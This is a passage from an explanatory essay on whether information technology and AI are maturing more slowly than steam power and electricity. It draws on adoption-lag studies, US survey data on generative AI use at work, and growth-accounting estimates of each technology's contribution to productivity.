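# Is Information Technology Maturing More Slowly Than Earlier Technologies? Software Flaws, Steam Power and Long Forecasts for AI

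## What "maturing" means, and the argument that rests on it

Steam engines, electric power, cars and computers all began as expensive, unreliable technologies that few people owned, and each took decades to become ordinary, a process loosely called maturing. Some people use these older cases to estimate how long a newer technology will need. They often discuss software, because after decades of use it still contains flaws that attackers exploit. On one view, information technology is therefore maturing as slowly as steam power did, or more slowly, and artificial intelligence, as a kind of information technology, should also take many decades. The quality of that forecast depends on what "maturing" means and on the year from which the counting starts, and people who draw the comparison tend to specify neither.

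Victor Yodaiken, who develops operating systems, made one of the shortest versions of the comparison. In 1995 he wrote to the RISKS Digest (1995), an online forum on the dangers of computers that Peter G. Neumann moderated for the Association for Computing Machinery. He sent it a historian's account of a boiler that blew up at Greenwich in 1803, after the boy who knew how to run the engine had gone off to catch eels. Repeating the passage in 2005, Yodaiken remarked that software "is still in the pre-safety equipment steam boiler stage". (The phrase is a little loose. The Greenwich boiler did have a safety valve, but the labourer who stopped the engine never released it.)

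Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents, had already drawn this parallel at length in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992), which IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021. She pointed out that steam engines improved faster than boilers because nobody properly understood what went on inside a boiler, and that computer hardware had likewise improved faster than the methods for writing software. She advised engineers to keep critical software simple, back it up with hardware, and test their favourite methods instead of trusting them, but she did not estimate how long software would take to mature.

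Gibbs (1994), in the *Scientific American* article *Software's Chronic Crisis*, came closer to giving a timetable. He judged that after 50 years of programming the industry was still years, perhaps decades, short of a mature engineering discipline. Research ideas typically took 18 years to become standard practice. Brad Cox, a professor he interviewed, compared programming to musket making before Eli Whitney, when craftsmen made each gun by hand and parts from one did not fit another. Gibbs allowed that universities, industry and government might close the gap within the decade if they worked together.

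In December 2006, KT asked on Full Disclosure, a mailing list about security flaws, how mature information security was and how long it would need to become stable. In the message, *comparing information security to other industries*, KT complained that after 20 years of work in the field, banks were still open to "trivial XSS attacks", in which an attacker plants hostile code in a web page that other people will view. Software was also still being broken by buffer overflows, in which a program accepts more data than it has set aside room for and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory.

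The answers came within a day and disagreed. Kletnieks (2006) replied that the car industry, at the same age, had got no further than Ford's Model A or Model T, and that people had taken a millennium to learn to build stone arches. A poster called coderman (2006) thought information security was nearer 40 years old than 20, tracing it to work at MIT in 1966. He said cars took 80 years to mature, from 1885 to 1965, or 90 if one counts up to the arrival of air bags. Albert (2006) thought cars took about 20. He wrote that most cars on sale in 1973 were "as buggy as software is today", and that legal penalties, consumer pressure and competition from Asian manufacturers who offered long guarantees then fixed the problem.

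So the same industry took 20, 80 or 90 years to mature, depending on what each person in the exchange was timing and the starting point they chose.

### Four senses of maturity

Muskets and stone arches are a different kind of technology from steam engines and computers, which economists call general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995) defines a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam, electricity and information technology are the usual examples.

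The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), gives figures that show how much such a technology can improve. Work that took 30 pounds of coal in one of Thomas Newcomen's early engines took 12.5 pounds in James Watt's engine, 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in those of the early twentieth. The railway is the obvious example of a further invention that steam made possible. The definition also implies that the first version of such a technology is usually not very good, so "how long did steam take?" is a question about a technology that kept changing.

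People run together several events that separate a first working machine from an economy that depends on it. In the case of the high-pressure steam engine, invention came soon after Watt's patent expired in 1800, when engineers had working designs. Arthur Woolf then turned it into a usable product in Cornwall, where the tin mines paid so much for coal that an economical engine was worth its troubles. Adoption, the decision of a particular person or firm to start using a technology, came much later in the textile mills, because high pressure did not pay there until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Diffusion, the spread through a whole society along with the reorganisation this requires, still had a long way to go in 1870, when mining and cotton used almost half of Britain's steam power and farms used hardly any. Even for this one improved type of engine, you could defend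 any date from about 1800 to after 1870 as the time when steam "arrived".

Maturity has at least four senses. A technology is mature in spread when most potential users have adopted it. It is mature in productivity when the economy as a whole has benefited from it. Economists usually look for that benefit in output per worker or in total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. A technology is mature in safety when its failures seldom injure people or destroy property. It is mature in security when it stands up well to deliberate attempts to make it fail.

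A technology can mature in different senses decades apart. British steam engines matched water wheels in total power in 1830, made their largest contribution to productivity growth in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, and stopped killing large numbers of people even later.

A fifth word, reliability, causes much of the confusion because its meaning is close to those of safety and security. Reliability is how seldom a system fails in ordinary use. Errors in the software that steered 4,000 baggage carts around 21 miles of track kept Denver's new airport shut, as Gibbs reported, and by June 1994 the delay was costing $1.1 million a day in interest and operating costs. This was a failure of reliability alone, since the software injured nobody and no one was attacking it.

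The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, had a safety problem. Leveson recounts that its designers removed the hardware interlocks that were standard on such machines and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave several patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. A safe machine need not be a reliable one. For example, a therapy machine that failed to switch on every second morning would be unreliable but, in this respect, safe.

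Crash counts are a poor measure of security, as an April 1995 issue of the RISKS Digest illustrates. In it, Tom Perrine of the San Diego Supercomputer Center wrote about SATAN, a newly released program that searched computers on a network for well-known weaknesses. Intruders had known about most of those holes for years. Affected computers could work perfectly well for their owners every day, and the flaws mattered only once somebody looked for them. Long trouble-free service is decent evidence that a bridge is sound, but it is much weaker evidence that a program is secure if nobody has yet tried to attack it.

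Security may also never be finished in the way safety can be, because attackers look for ways round each defence, and boiler makers faced no such opponent. Another reply in *comparing information security to other industries* answered KT's "how long" with "how about never?" and asked when law enforcement would mature to the point where there was no crime. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't rule out maturity. Crime never reaches zero, but it does rise and fall, and one city can be much safer than another. A technology could be mature in security in that sense if attacks on it were rare, expensive and seldom ruinous.

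KT had asked about security, but none of the three people who gave car figures on the mailing list said how long cars took to become secure, for example against theft. What coderman called "auto security" was safety. He ended his 80 years at *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on dangerous car design, and his optional extra ten at air bags. Albert was timing reliability, and Kletnieks seems to have had the general quality of the product in mind. The boiler comparison doesn't address security either. The causes that Leveson lists for the explosions include poor iron, bad workmanship, ill-trained operators and owners who overrode the safety devices to get more work done, but not sabotage.

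Zimmermann (2006) raised a different objection, which does carry over from one sense of "maturing" to another. He wrote that the other industries KT had named had established procedures and laws for building and checking their products, while the computer industry had none. If he was right, mature industries differ from immature ones partly in their rules, which do not appear after a fixed number of years.

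### Where the clock starts

Whichever sense of maturity one uses, one still has to choose a first year. Steam could begin with Newcomen's engine of 1712, Watt's patent of 1769 or the high-pressure engines that followed the patent's expiry in 1800. Computing could begin in the 1940s (Gibbs's 50 years of programming, counted back from 1994, gives 1944), with the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, or in 1977, when the Apple II and its rivals brought ready-made personal computers to a mass market.

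The table gives each technology's age in 2026 and at one earlier milestone. For steam, the milestone is 1830, when it matched water power in Britain. For computing, it is 2006, when KT asked how mature the field was.

| Starting point | Year | Age in 2026 | Age at the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam: Newcomen's engine | 1712 | 314 | 118 |
| Steam: Watt's patent | 1769 | 257 | 61 |
| Steam: high-pressure engines | 1800 | 226 | 30 |
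| Computing: first programming | 1944 | 82 | 62 |
| Computing: microprocessor | 1971 | 55 | 35 |
| Computing: mass-market PCs | 1977 | 49 | 29 |

Steam took either 118 or 30 years to catch up with the water wheel, depending on which engine the count starts from. Any comparison of computing's age with steam's also depends on the starting dates. If we count computing from personal computers and steam from Newcomen, computing today is where steam was in 1761, before Watt had patented anything. If we count computing from the 1940s and steam from Watt, the equivalent year is 1851, one year before the US Congress passed the law that finally reduced steamboat explosions. If we count from the first programs and high-pressure steam, it is 1882, when Britain was getting its boilers under control. So even before anyone examines any software, the choice of dates can make Yodaiken's "pre-safety equipment"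 stage a reasonable description of it or a bad one.

The choice of starting dates affects careful scholarship too. Crafts observes that electricity gave American growth its main boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations, and that the corresponding lag after Watt's engine was about 80 years. Electricity looks twice as fast, but the comparison measures it from a commercial service and steam from an improvement to a machine that miners had been using for half a century. If we start instead with Newcomen's engine and Michael Faraday's discovery of induction in 1831, the lags are nearly 140 years for steam and about 90 for electricity. Electricity is still faster, but the lags one would apply to a new technology depend on the starting dates.

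The right start date depends on the subject. For boiler explosions, 1800 is sensible, since Watt's engines ran at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch and he had opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. For productivity, the natural choice seems to be the date when businesses could first buy an engine. For computer security, one might well prefer the date when strangers could first reach computers over a network, which is later than the first computer and does not match any of the three dates in the table.

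This problem is worse for AI. Researchers usually date the field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which makes it 70 years old, but most of the public first encountered it when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. If AI takes 80 years to produce large productivity gains, as steam did, they would arrive in 2036 counting from the workshop, or in 2102 counting from ChatGPT.

### The argument in four steps

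The people quoted above were writing about software, and between 1992 and 2006 none of them offered a forecast for AI. The step from their comparison to a long forecast is a separate piece of reasoning, which goes like this:

1. Earlier technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the car, took many decades to mature.
2. Information technology is taking as long or longer, as its persistent security flaws show.
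3. AI is a technology of the same kind.
4. So AI's large effects, or its high capabilities, are many decades away.

"Mature" in the first premise can have any of the four senses, and the evidence for that premise comes mostly from spread, productivity and safety. The second premise is about security. "The same kind" in the third could mean that AI is a general-purpose technology, or more narrowly that it is software and will have the faults of software.

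The conclusion can be a forecast about AI's capability or about its effects. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, and effects are the changes to work, output and daily life once people use it. A person could expect very capable systems soon but large effects late. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold roughly this position, though they base it on diffusion rather than security flaws. The stronger version of the conclusion is that the capable systems themselves are decades away.

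## How fast steam, electricity, computers and AI have spread

The first two premises of the long forecast concern how slowly earlier technologies and information technology mature. They are easiest to check by looking at how fast technologies spread, because governments and trade bodies have long counted ships, telephones and computers. The counts support the first premise but not the second. Computers reached most countries far sooner after their invention than steam or electricity did. American workers have also taken up generative AI (software that produces text, images or code on request) faster than they took up the computer, unless AI's start is dated to the 1950s.

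### Reading an arrival date off a curve

The traditional measure of a technology's spread is the share of possible users who have adopted it. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of corn land in the American Midwest that farmers sowed with hybrid seed. He got an S-shaped curve, which rose slowly, then quickly, and levelled off when few farmers were left to switch. Drawing such a curve requires knowing who has adopted the technology and who hasn't, and for most technologies in most countries nobody kept that record. A factory with one electric motor also counts the same on the curve as a factory with a thousand.

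Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, avoided both problems by using national totals, such as the tonnage of steam and motor ships, the output of power stations or the number of personal computers. They inferred the year a technology arrived in a country from the shape of that country's series. The adoption lag is the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival. The method is easiest to follow in a working draft with the same title, Comin and Hobijn (2008).

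They treat a technology as a series of versions. A country that has just started using it has only a few versions to choose from, so each new one makes a big difference (the second kind of truck opens up more new uses than the forty-first) and the amount in use climbs steeply. Later versions add less, and growth settles to a steady rate. If you plot the logarithm of the amount in use against time, the line bends near the start and then straightens.

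With their constants filled in and the symbols simplified, the equation is:

*m* = *a* + *y* + *bt* + *c* [0.3 ln(*t* − *T*) − 0.7(*y* − *l*)]

Here *m* is the logarithm of the amount in use in year *t*, *y* is the logarithm of national income, *y* − *l* is the logarithm of income per head, and *T* is the year of arrival. The line bends because of the term ln(*t* − *T*). A logarithm rises as much between the first year and the tenth as between the tenth and the hundredth, so this term curves the line strongly just after *T* and hardly at all a century later. If two countries have the same income, the one whose line is flattening faster must have got the technology more recently.

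The 0.3 and 0.7 come from other research, on price mark-ups and on labour's share of income. Comin and Hobijn fitted *b* and *c* to American data, which they trusted most, and used those values for every other country. That left only *T* and *a* to estimate for each technology in each country.

Their worked example is merchant shipping. They date the steamship from 1788, when an inventor took out the first American patent on a steamboat design, and estimate that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813 (a lag of 25 years), Argentina in 1868 (80 years), Japan in 1901 (113 years) and Nigeria in 1959 (171 years).

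The other number, *a*, measures intensity of use, or how much of the technology a country uses once it has it. A later *T* shifts the curve to the right, and a higher *a* raises it. Japan got steamships 33 years after Argentina but has the higher curve, which Comin and Hobijn attribute to more intensive use. The height of the curve does not affect the estimated arrival date.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) covers 25 technologies in 139 countries. Over two centuries, the gap in adoption lags between Western countries and the rest narrowed, but the gap in intensity of use widened. The average non-Western country in the data uses a technology 47% as intensively as Western countries do. A technology can therefore reach almost every country and still be scarce in most of them, so a short adoption lag is not enough to make it mature in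 spread.

### Two centuries of shrinking lags

In their published study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention (47 in the draft). In the draft, the standard deviation is 39 years, and differences between technologies account for about twice as much of the variation as differences between countries. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years.

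On average, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention. The trend is almost the same for technologies invented before 1950 as for those invented after it, so adoption was speeding up long before computers. Comin and Hobijn add that the trend can't go on forever, because lags that keep shrinking by a fixed number of years would eventually fall below zero.

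Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, have since extended the exercise. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* covers 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding three generations of mobile network, solar power, wind power and electric cars. The average lag is 41 years. The table gives a selection, with the number of country estimates that the economists judged good enough to keep.

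| Technology | Counted from | Mean lag (years) | Estimates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 38 of 63 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 38 of 84 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 60 of 121 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 63 of 64 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 43 of 45 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 32 of 54 |

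Fink and colleagues fitted a line to the logarithm of the lags and found that the lag falls by 1.11% for each later year of invention. At that rate, it halves about every 62 years (ln 2 / 0.0111). On the fitted line, a technology invented in 1820 takes about 77 years to arrive, one from 1882 about 39, one from 1944 just under 20 and one from 2006 just under 10.

The decline is much slower in rich countries, at 0.68% a year, which halves the lag every 102 years. Rich countries had less room to improve, since their fitted lag for an 1820 technology was already about 39 years. The date of invention also explains less of the variation in (logged) lags among advanced economies, 20% compared with 47% worldwide.

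Some recent technologies have still spread slowly. Solar power, which Fink and colleagues date from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, has a mean lag of 56 years, longer than the telephone's. Electric cars took 37 years, counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype, though the count could start far earlier because people were driving electric cars around 1900. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, ease of scaling up and government policy may explain why these technologies spread more slowly than digital ones.

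### How much of the trend survives checking

In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Fink and colleagues report that lags fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The second date looks like a slip. Only two of the 31 technologies date from after 2000, and their mean lags are 7 years for 3G and 2 years for 4G, so their average can't be 15. The paper's estimates for all technologies from 1950 onwards average about 16.5 years, so Fink and colleagues probably meant "post-1950".

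More seriously, 4G is an odd technology to compare with the steamship because it upgraded mobile networks that countries already had. The 4G data cover everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues also date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but they date mobile phones from the first call on a portable handset in 1973, and ships from a patent. The 4G figures therefore leave out years of development that the others include. About a tenth of the estimated dates for 4G's arrival in a country are earlier than the Norwegian launch.

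Without the three mobile networks, the trend is weaker but still there. For technologies invented before 1990, the lag falls by 0.92% for each later year of invention, so it halves about every 75 years instead of every 62. For those invented after 1990, it falls by 5.7% a year and halves every 12 years, but this result is based entirely on 2G, 3G and 4G, and for advanced economies on just 12 estimates. Fink and colleagues advise caution about the advanced-economy figure. The same caution should apply to the whole post-1990 result, because three generations of one product are weak evidence about technology in general.

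Recent lags also look short partly because there hasn't been time to observe long ones. The 4G data end in 2023, so they can't include a lag of more than 14 years, whereas the steamship data include Nigeria's full 171-year wait. A technology's average lag leaves out countries that don't have it yet. Comin and Hobijn point out a bias in the other direction. Poor countries often lack usable data on the oldest technologies, which they adopted most slowly, so the old lags look shorter than they were.

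The lag for personal computers depends heavily on the choice of 1973 as the starting date. That was the year of the first computer built around a microprocessor, and the average country in the sample got personal computers 14 years later, in 1987. Counting from the first programs in 1944 instead gives a lag of 43 years, about the same as the overall average for all technologies. A fair comparison also needs earlier starting dates for electricity and steam. Counting electricity from Faraday's discovery in 1831 raises its lag from 49 years to 100, and counting steamships from Newcomen's engine of 1712 raises theirs from 119 years to 195. Computing still has the shortest lag by a wide margin.

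Fink and colleagues discarded their estimates for 958 of 2,233 country-technology pairs (43%) because the estimated arrival date was more than ten years before the invention or too uncertain to use. They discarded only one of 64 estimates for personal computers but 90 of 139 for the telephone. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of theirs. They attributed the failures to noisy data, to wars and decolonisation that bent the curve the wrong way, and to data series that begin long after the technology arrived, when the curve is already straight.

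Some of the estimates that passed the test are also odd. The averages and deviations in the 2008 draft imply that passenger railways reached Britain 106 years after 1825, in about 1931, even though Britain opened the first public railway. Comin and Mestieri later left Britain out when they fitted the common railway curve, because the British series lacks the early years. The date for any single country deserves little weight, though errors like this should matter less in an average over dozens of countries.

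The three averages of 45, 42 and 41 years are also not independent, because Comin is an author of two of the papers, and Fink and colleagues reused his dataset and adapted his code. All three depend on the assumption that the curve bends the same way everywhere. Comin and Mestieri tested this by letting the bend differ from country to country. In 94% of cases they could not reject a common bend, which may partly reflect noisy data, but letting the bend vary hardly changed the trend in the lags outside the West (1.01% a year instead of 1.06%).

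The direction of the trend looks solid, but its exact speed is uncertain. The data don't support an estimate much more precise than a halving time of 60 to 75 years for the world and around a century for rich countries. On this measure, information technology has spread faster than steam and electricity, so the second premise of the long forecast fails.

### One clock for one country

An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, which may be long before most people there use it. This is a severe limitation for generative AI, which arrives almost instantly. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of the world's traffic to generative AI services at launch and about 25% a month later. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had roughly 500 million unique users a month. Chatbots can spread this quickly because they need only the phones and connections people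 already have, whereas steamships needed ports and coal depots. Their spread therefore has to be measured by how many people use them and how much, and the longest comparable records of that are American.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare four technologies by counting years from each one's "first usable product". The starting points are the line that carried power from Niagara Falls in 1896 for electricity, the first mass-market machines of 1977 for computers, the commercial opening of 1995 for the internet, and the February 2019 release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 for generative AI.

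Counted this way, 25% of employed Americans used a computer at work in year 7 (1984), 37% in year 12, 46% in year 16 and 56% in year 26. Internet use rose faster, from 16% in 1997 to 26% in 2000 and 42% in 2001, and was still 42% in 2003. The 16-point rise in a single year may partly reflect a difference in the survey questions. Generative AI use was 33% in mid-2024 and 45% in the second quarter of 2026, a little over seven years after GPT-2. Internet use was at about the same level at that age, while computer use took 16 years to reach it.

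The gap is similar at home. Between 39% and 45% of adults used generative AI in its fifth and sixth years. Household internet access reached that range in its fifth year, computer ownership in its 22nd and electric service in its 26th.

GPT-2 is a debatable starting point. Programmers and researchers could experiment with it, but few other people had heard of it, and it wasn't seen as an office tool. Counting from ChatGPT makes AI's spread look much faster, with 45% of workers using generative AI after three and a half years. Esposito and Zhang treat ChatGPT as a later stage, the "mass standard", and its counterpart for computers is the IBM PC of 1981, so a fair comparison has to move both starting points. The table does this for each stage they define and adds a row for the beginnings of the two fields. It shows how long each technology took to reach about the same share of workers, which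 was 46% for computers (in 1993) and 45% for generative AI (in 2026).

| Clock starts at | Computers | Years to 46% | AI | Years to 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the field | First programs, 1944 | 49 | Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 |
| Breakthrough | Microprocessor, 1971 | 22 | AlexNet, 2012 | 13½ |
| First usable product | Mass-market PCs, 1977 | 16 | GPT-2, 2019 | 7 |
| Mass standard | IBM PC, 1981 | 12 | ChatGPT, 2022 | 3½ |

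(AlexNet was the image-recognition program that convinced many researchers that large neural networks worked.) AI is ahead by a factor of roughly one and a half to three and a half in three rows and behind in the other. The row where it is behind is also the least like-for-like comparison, because the 45% covers only generative AI and not older kinds, such as spam filters, which workers had been using for years without thinking of them as AI.

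The starting date for electricity is even more questionable. Esposito and Zhang class the Pearl Street power station of 1882 as part of the breakthrough and start counting at Niagara, 14 years later, although Pearl Street was already selling electricity. If the count starts at Pearl Street, homes took 40 years rather than 26 to reach the level of use that generative AI reached in five or six. Their choice of date therefore narrows AI's lead over electricity.

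AI has spread quickly partly because it runs on equipment people already had. In 1984, an office worker could not use a computer unless somebody bought one, and the price made managers hesitate. By 2022, office workers had computers and internet connections, and could try ChatGPT for free. It might be fairer to compare AI with other software that ran on machines people already owned, such as web search or the spreadsheet, but Esposito and Zhang have no data series for those.

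### Users, hours and firms

The 45% figure comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) explains that the survey first measured generative AI use in August 2024 and has repeated the questions every quarter since. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results in its FRED database as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The share of employed adults using generative AI for work fell from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 31.0% in the fourth, then rose every quarter to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure.

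In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) use an online panel, which could include too many people who like computers. To address this, they weight the sample to match the government's main labour survey. Their figure for ChatGPT use also agrees closely with that of a survey that picked addresses at random and included people without internet access. However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists one recent survey of use at work that shows a fall, whereas Bick and colleagues' survey and a Gallup poll show a continued rise towards 50%.

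The larger difficulty is that someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email a month can answer yes to the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The same survey's questions about the past week and about hours give much lower figures. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that by the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week. Workers used it for 6.3% of all work hours and estimated that it saved them 2.2% of hours.

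AI use measured in hours is therefore about a seventh of AI use measured in people. Close to half of American workers use AI, but measured in hours its spread has barely started. This difference matters more for judging maturity than the choice between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

These figures don't show that AI has spread more slowly than the computer did. The 25% for 1984 counts everyone who used a computer at work, presumably including people who did so for ten minutes a day, and Esposito and Zhang give no series of computer hours to compare with the 6.3%. Their closest historical measure is the share of factory power that came from electric motors, which was a tenth eight years after Niagara. The comparison is loose, because hours of office work and horsepower are different quantities, but it suggests that AI's depth of use, counted from GPT-2, is on a path more like electricity's than the head-count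 implies. Counted from ChatGPT, AI reached 6.3% in less than half that time.

Bick and colleagues call adoption of generative AI "widespread but shallow". They gave workers a list of the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from a government database, and asked which ones they did and which of those involved generative AI. More than 20% of workers use it in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one occupation in six. Usage is above 20% for two-fifths of individual tasks and above 70% for none. Managers, financial staff and computer workers use it most, and people in personal services least. Workers who do nearly the same job often differ in whether they use it at all.

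Fewer still use AI every day. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 24% of those who use AI at work had used it every day in the previous week, and 30% had not used it at all that week. If 24% of the 45% of workers who use generative AI in the Bick survey also used it daily, about 11% of American workers would be daily users. The two surveys' results differ, though: in the Bick survey, only about 13% of users had gone a week without it.

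Esposito and Zhang report Census Bureau figures showing that 24% of American businesses with employees used AI by October 2026. The figure was 3.7% in September 2023, but the two are not directly comparable because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had previously asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and the share saying yes had reached 10% by October 2025. When it began asking about AI in any business function, the share was immediately 17%. The new wording thus added about as many points in a month as actual growth added over the following 11 months. In a Federal Reserve research note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) puts the end-2025 figure at about 18% and calculates that adoption under the old question grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Adoption has grown fast under each question taken separately.

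Esposito and Zhang note that 24% of firms is close to the share of workers who used computers seven years after the first mass-market machines. But a share of firms isn't directly comparable to a share of workers. A bakery with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000, and many people use a chatbot at work without any decision by their employer. If firms are the right unit, for instance because productivity depends on how companies reorganise, the 24% for AI should be compared with the share of businesses that had computers in 1984.

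People may come to use generative AI for more of their work as they gain experience with it. Bick and colleagues found that people who have used it for longer use it for more of their tasks, and that workers whose jobs include one task well suited to it are more likely to use it for their other tasks too. They think workers learn the tool once and then apply what they learned to new tasks. So far, use per person has grown slowly. Dividing the assisted hours by the number of people who used AI in the past week suggests that it helped with about 14.5% of a typical user's hours in the third quarter of 2024 and about 16% in the second quarter of 2026. Most of the growth in assisted hours over that period came from new users.

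## How long each technology took to raise productivity

Counting users and hours measures how far a technology has spread, but not how much it adds to a country's output, which is the second sense of maturity. Economists usually estimate that contribution with growth accounting, which splits a country's economic growth into parts and credits each part to a cause. Nicholas Crafts used the method to compare steam, electricity and computing. On his figures, computing raised productivity far sooner than steam did. Whether it also did so sooner than electricity depends on what one counts, and the period when computing contributed most to growth was short.

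### How growth accounting works

An economy can produce more because it has more workers, because the workers have more equipment, or because they make better use of what they have. The basic equation has a term for each:

growth of output = (labour's share of income × growth of labour) + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + growth of total factor productivity

Income shares serve as weights because, in competitive markets, what an input earns reflects what it adds to output. Economists calculate the last term by subtraction, so it includes measurement errors as well as better methods.

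To find the contribution of one technology, economists give it terms of its own:

contribution = (income share of the technology's capital × growth of that capital) + (output share of the industry that supplies it × growth of that industry's own total factor productivity)

The first term covers businesses acquiring more of the machines, and the second covers suppliers learning to make or run them more cheaply. If the aim is to explain output per worker, the first term uses capital per worker.

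For example, Crafts reports in the 2004 version of his steam study that British railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year between 1850 and 1870 and that railway profits were 2.1% of national income, so the first term is 0.021 × 5.9, or 0.12 percentage points a year. The railways' total factor productivity grew by 3.5% a year and their receipts equalled 4.0% of national income, so the second term is 0.04 × 3.5, or 0.14. Together, the two terms show that railways added 0.26 points a year to the growth of British output per worker.

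A technology's contribution to economic growth depends on its share of national income as well as how fast its stock grows. American businesses' stock of computer hardware grew by 28.8% a year from 1974 to 1990, according to *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001). But hardware earned only 1% of national income, so it added 0.29 percentage points a year to growth.

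### Steam

Crafts's estimates for steam cover 150 years. The table shows how many percentage points each use of steam added to annual growth in British output per worker.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
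| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam contributed almost nothing to productivity growth before 1830, and its contribution peaked 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent. The price of steam power explains much of the delay. A textile mill in a district with cheap coal, such as Manchester, paid about £20 a year per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910, largely because engineers moved to higher pressures. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. Even in 1870, they were unprofitable on voyages longer than about 3,500 miles, but by the 1890s they could sail profitably from Britain to the Far East.

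Crafts concludes that steam realised its potential only with high pressure, after 1850. This fits the mills and ships, but it fits the railways less well, because locomotives had run on high-pressure steam from the beginning. The railways, which supplied nearly two-thirds of steam's peak contribution, needed a network. By 1855 they had absorbed capital worth 30% of a year's national income, and their contribution dropped to 0.07 points once Britain had built most of its main lines.

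Crafts's figures suggest fairly clearly that steam started slowly because few industries used it, rather than because the engines were poor. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year in both 1800–30 and 1870–1910, but the additional engines contributed only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the first period, compared with 0.09 in the second. The contribution was larger in the second period because steam engines' share of income was 2.2%, up from 0.4% in the first. Any technology that starts small has to go through a phase like this, however good it is.

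But the steam sector stayed small because water power remained cheaper for most users for decades. A steam engine cost £56 per horsepower to buy in 1800 and £60 in 1830. Computing also began with a small share, as hardware, software and communications equipment together earned 3.3% of income in 1974–90. But computers became cheaper so fast that businesses could multiply their stock of them within a few years. As Crafts remarks, steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Steam's poor engines and its small sector are therefore mostly the same explanation, since the sector was small because the engines were poor value.

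Limited engineering knowledge and weak incentives both slowed the gains from steam power. By the early 1830s the high-pressure engines of the Cornish mines were saving £84,300 of coal a year, yet they made up only 5 to 10% of British steam power. Lancashire mill owners had little reason to adopt them because they had cheap coal and wanted a steady, reliable engine.

### Why factories had to be rebuilt for electricity

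Electricity is the technology that economists most often compare with computers, largely because of Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) asked why economists' usual measure of technical progress had fallen almost to zero just as microelectronics, lasers and biotechnology were arriving. He argued that the dynamo, which generates electric current, had also been slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison began selling electricity from a central power station in 1882, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

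*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factory floor in the intervening years. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of every floor. Belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this meant workers carried half-finished goods back and forth across the building.

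The first factory owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. At one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s, some factories changed to "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. "Unit drive", which spread later, gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

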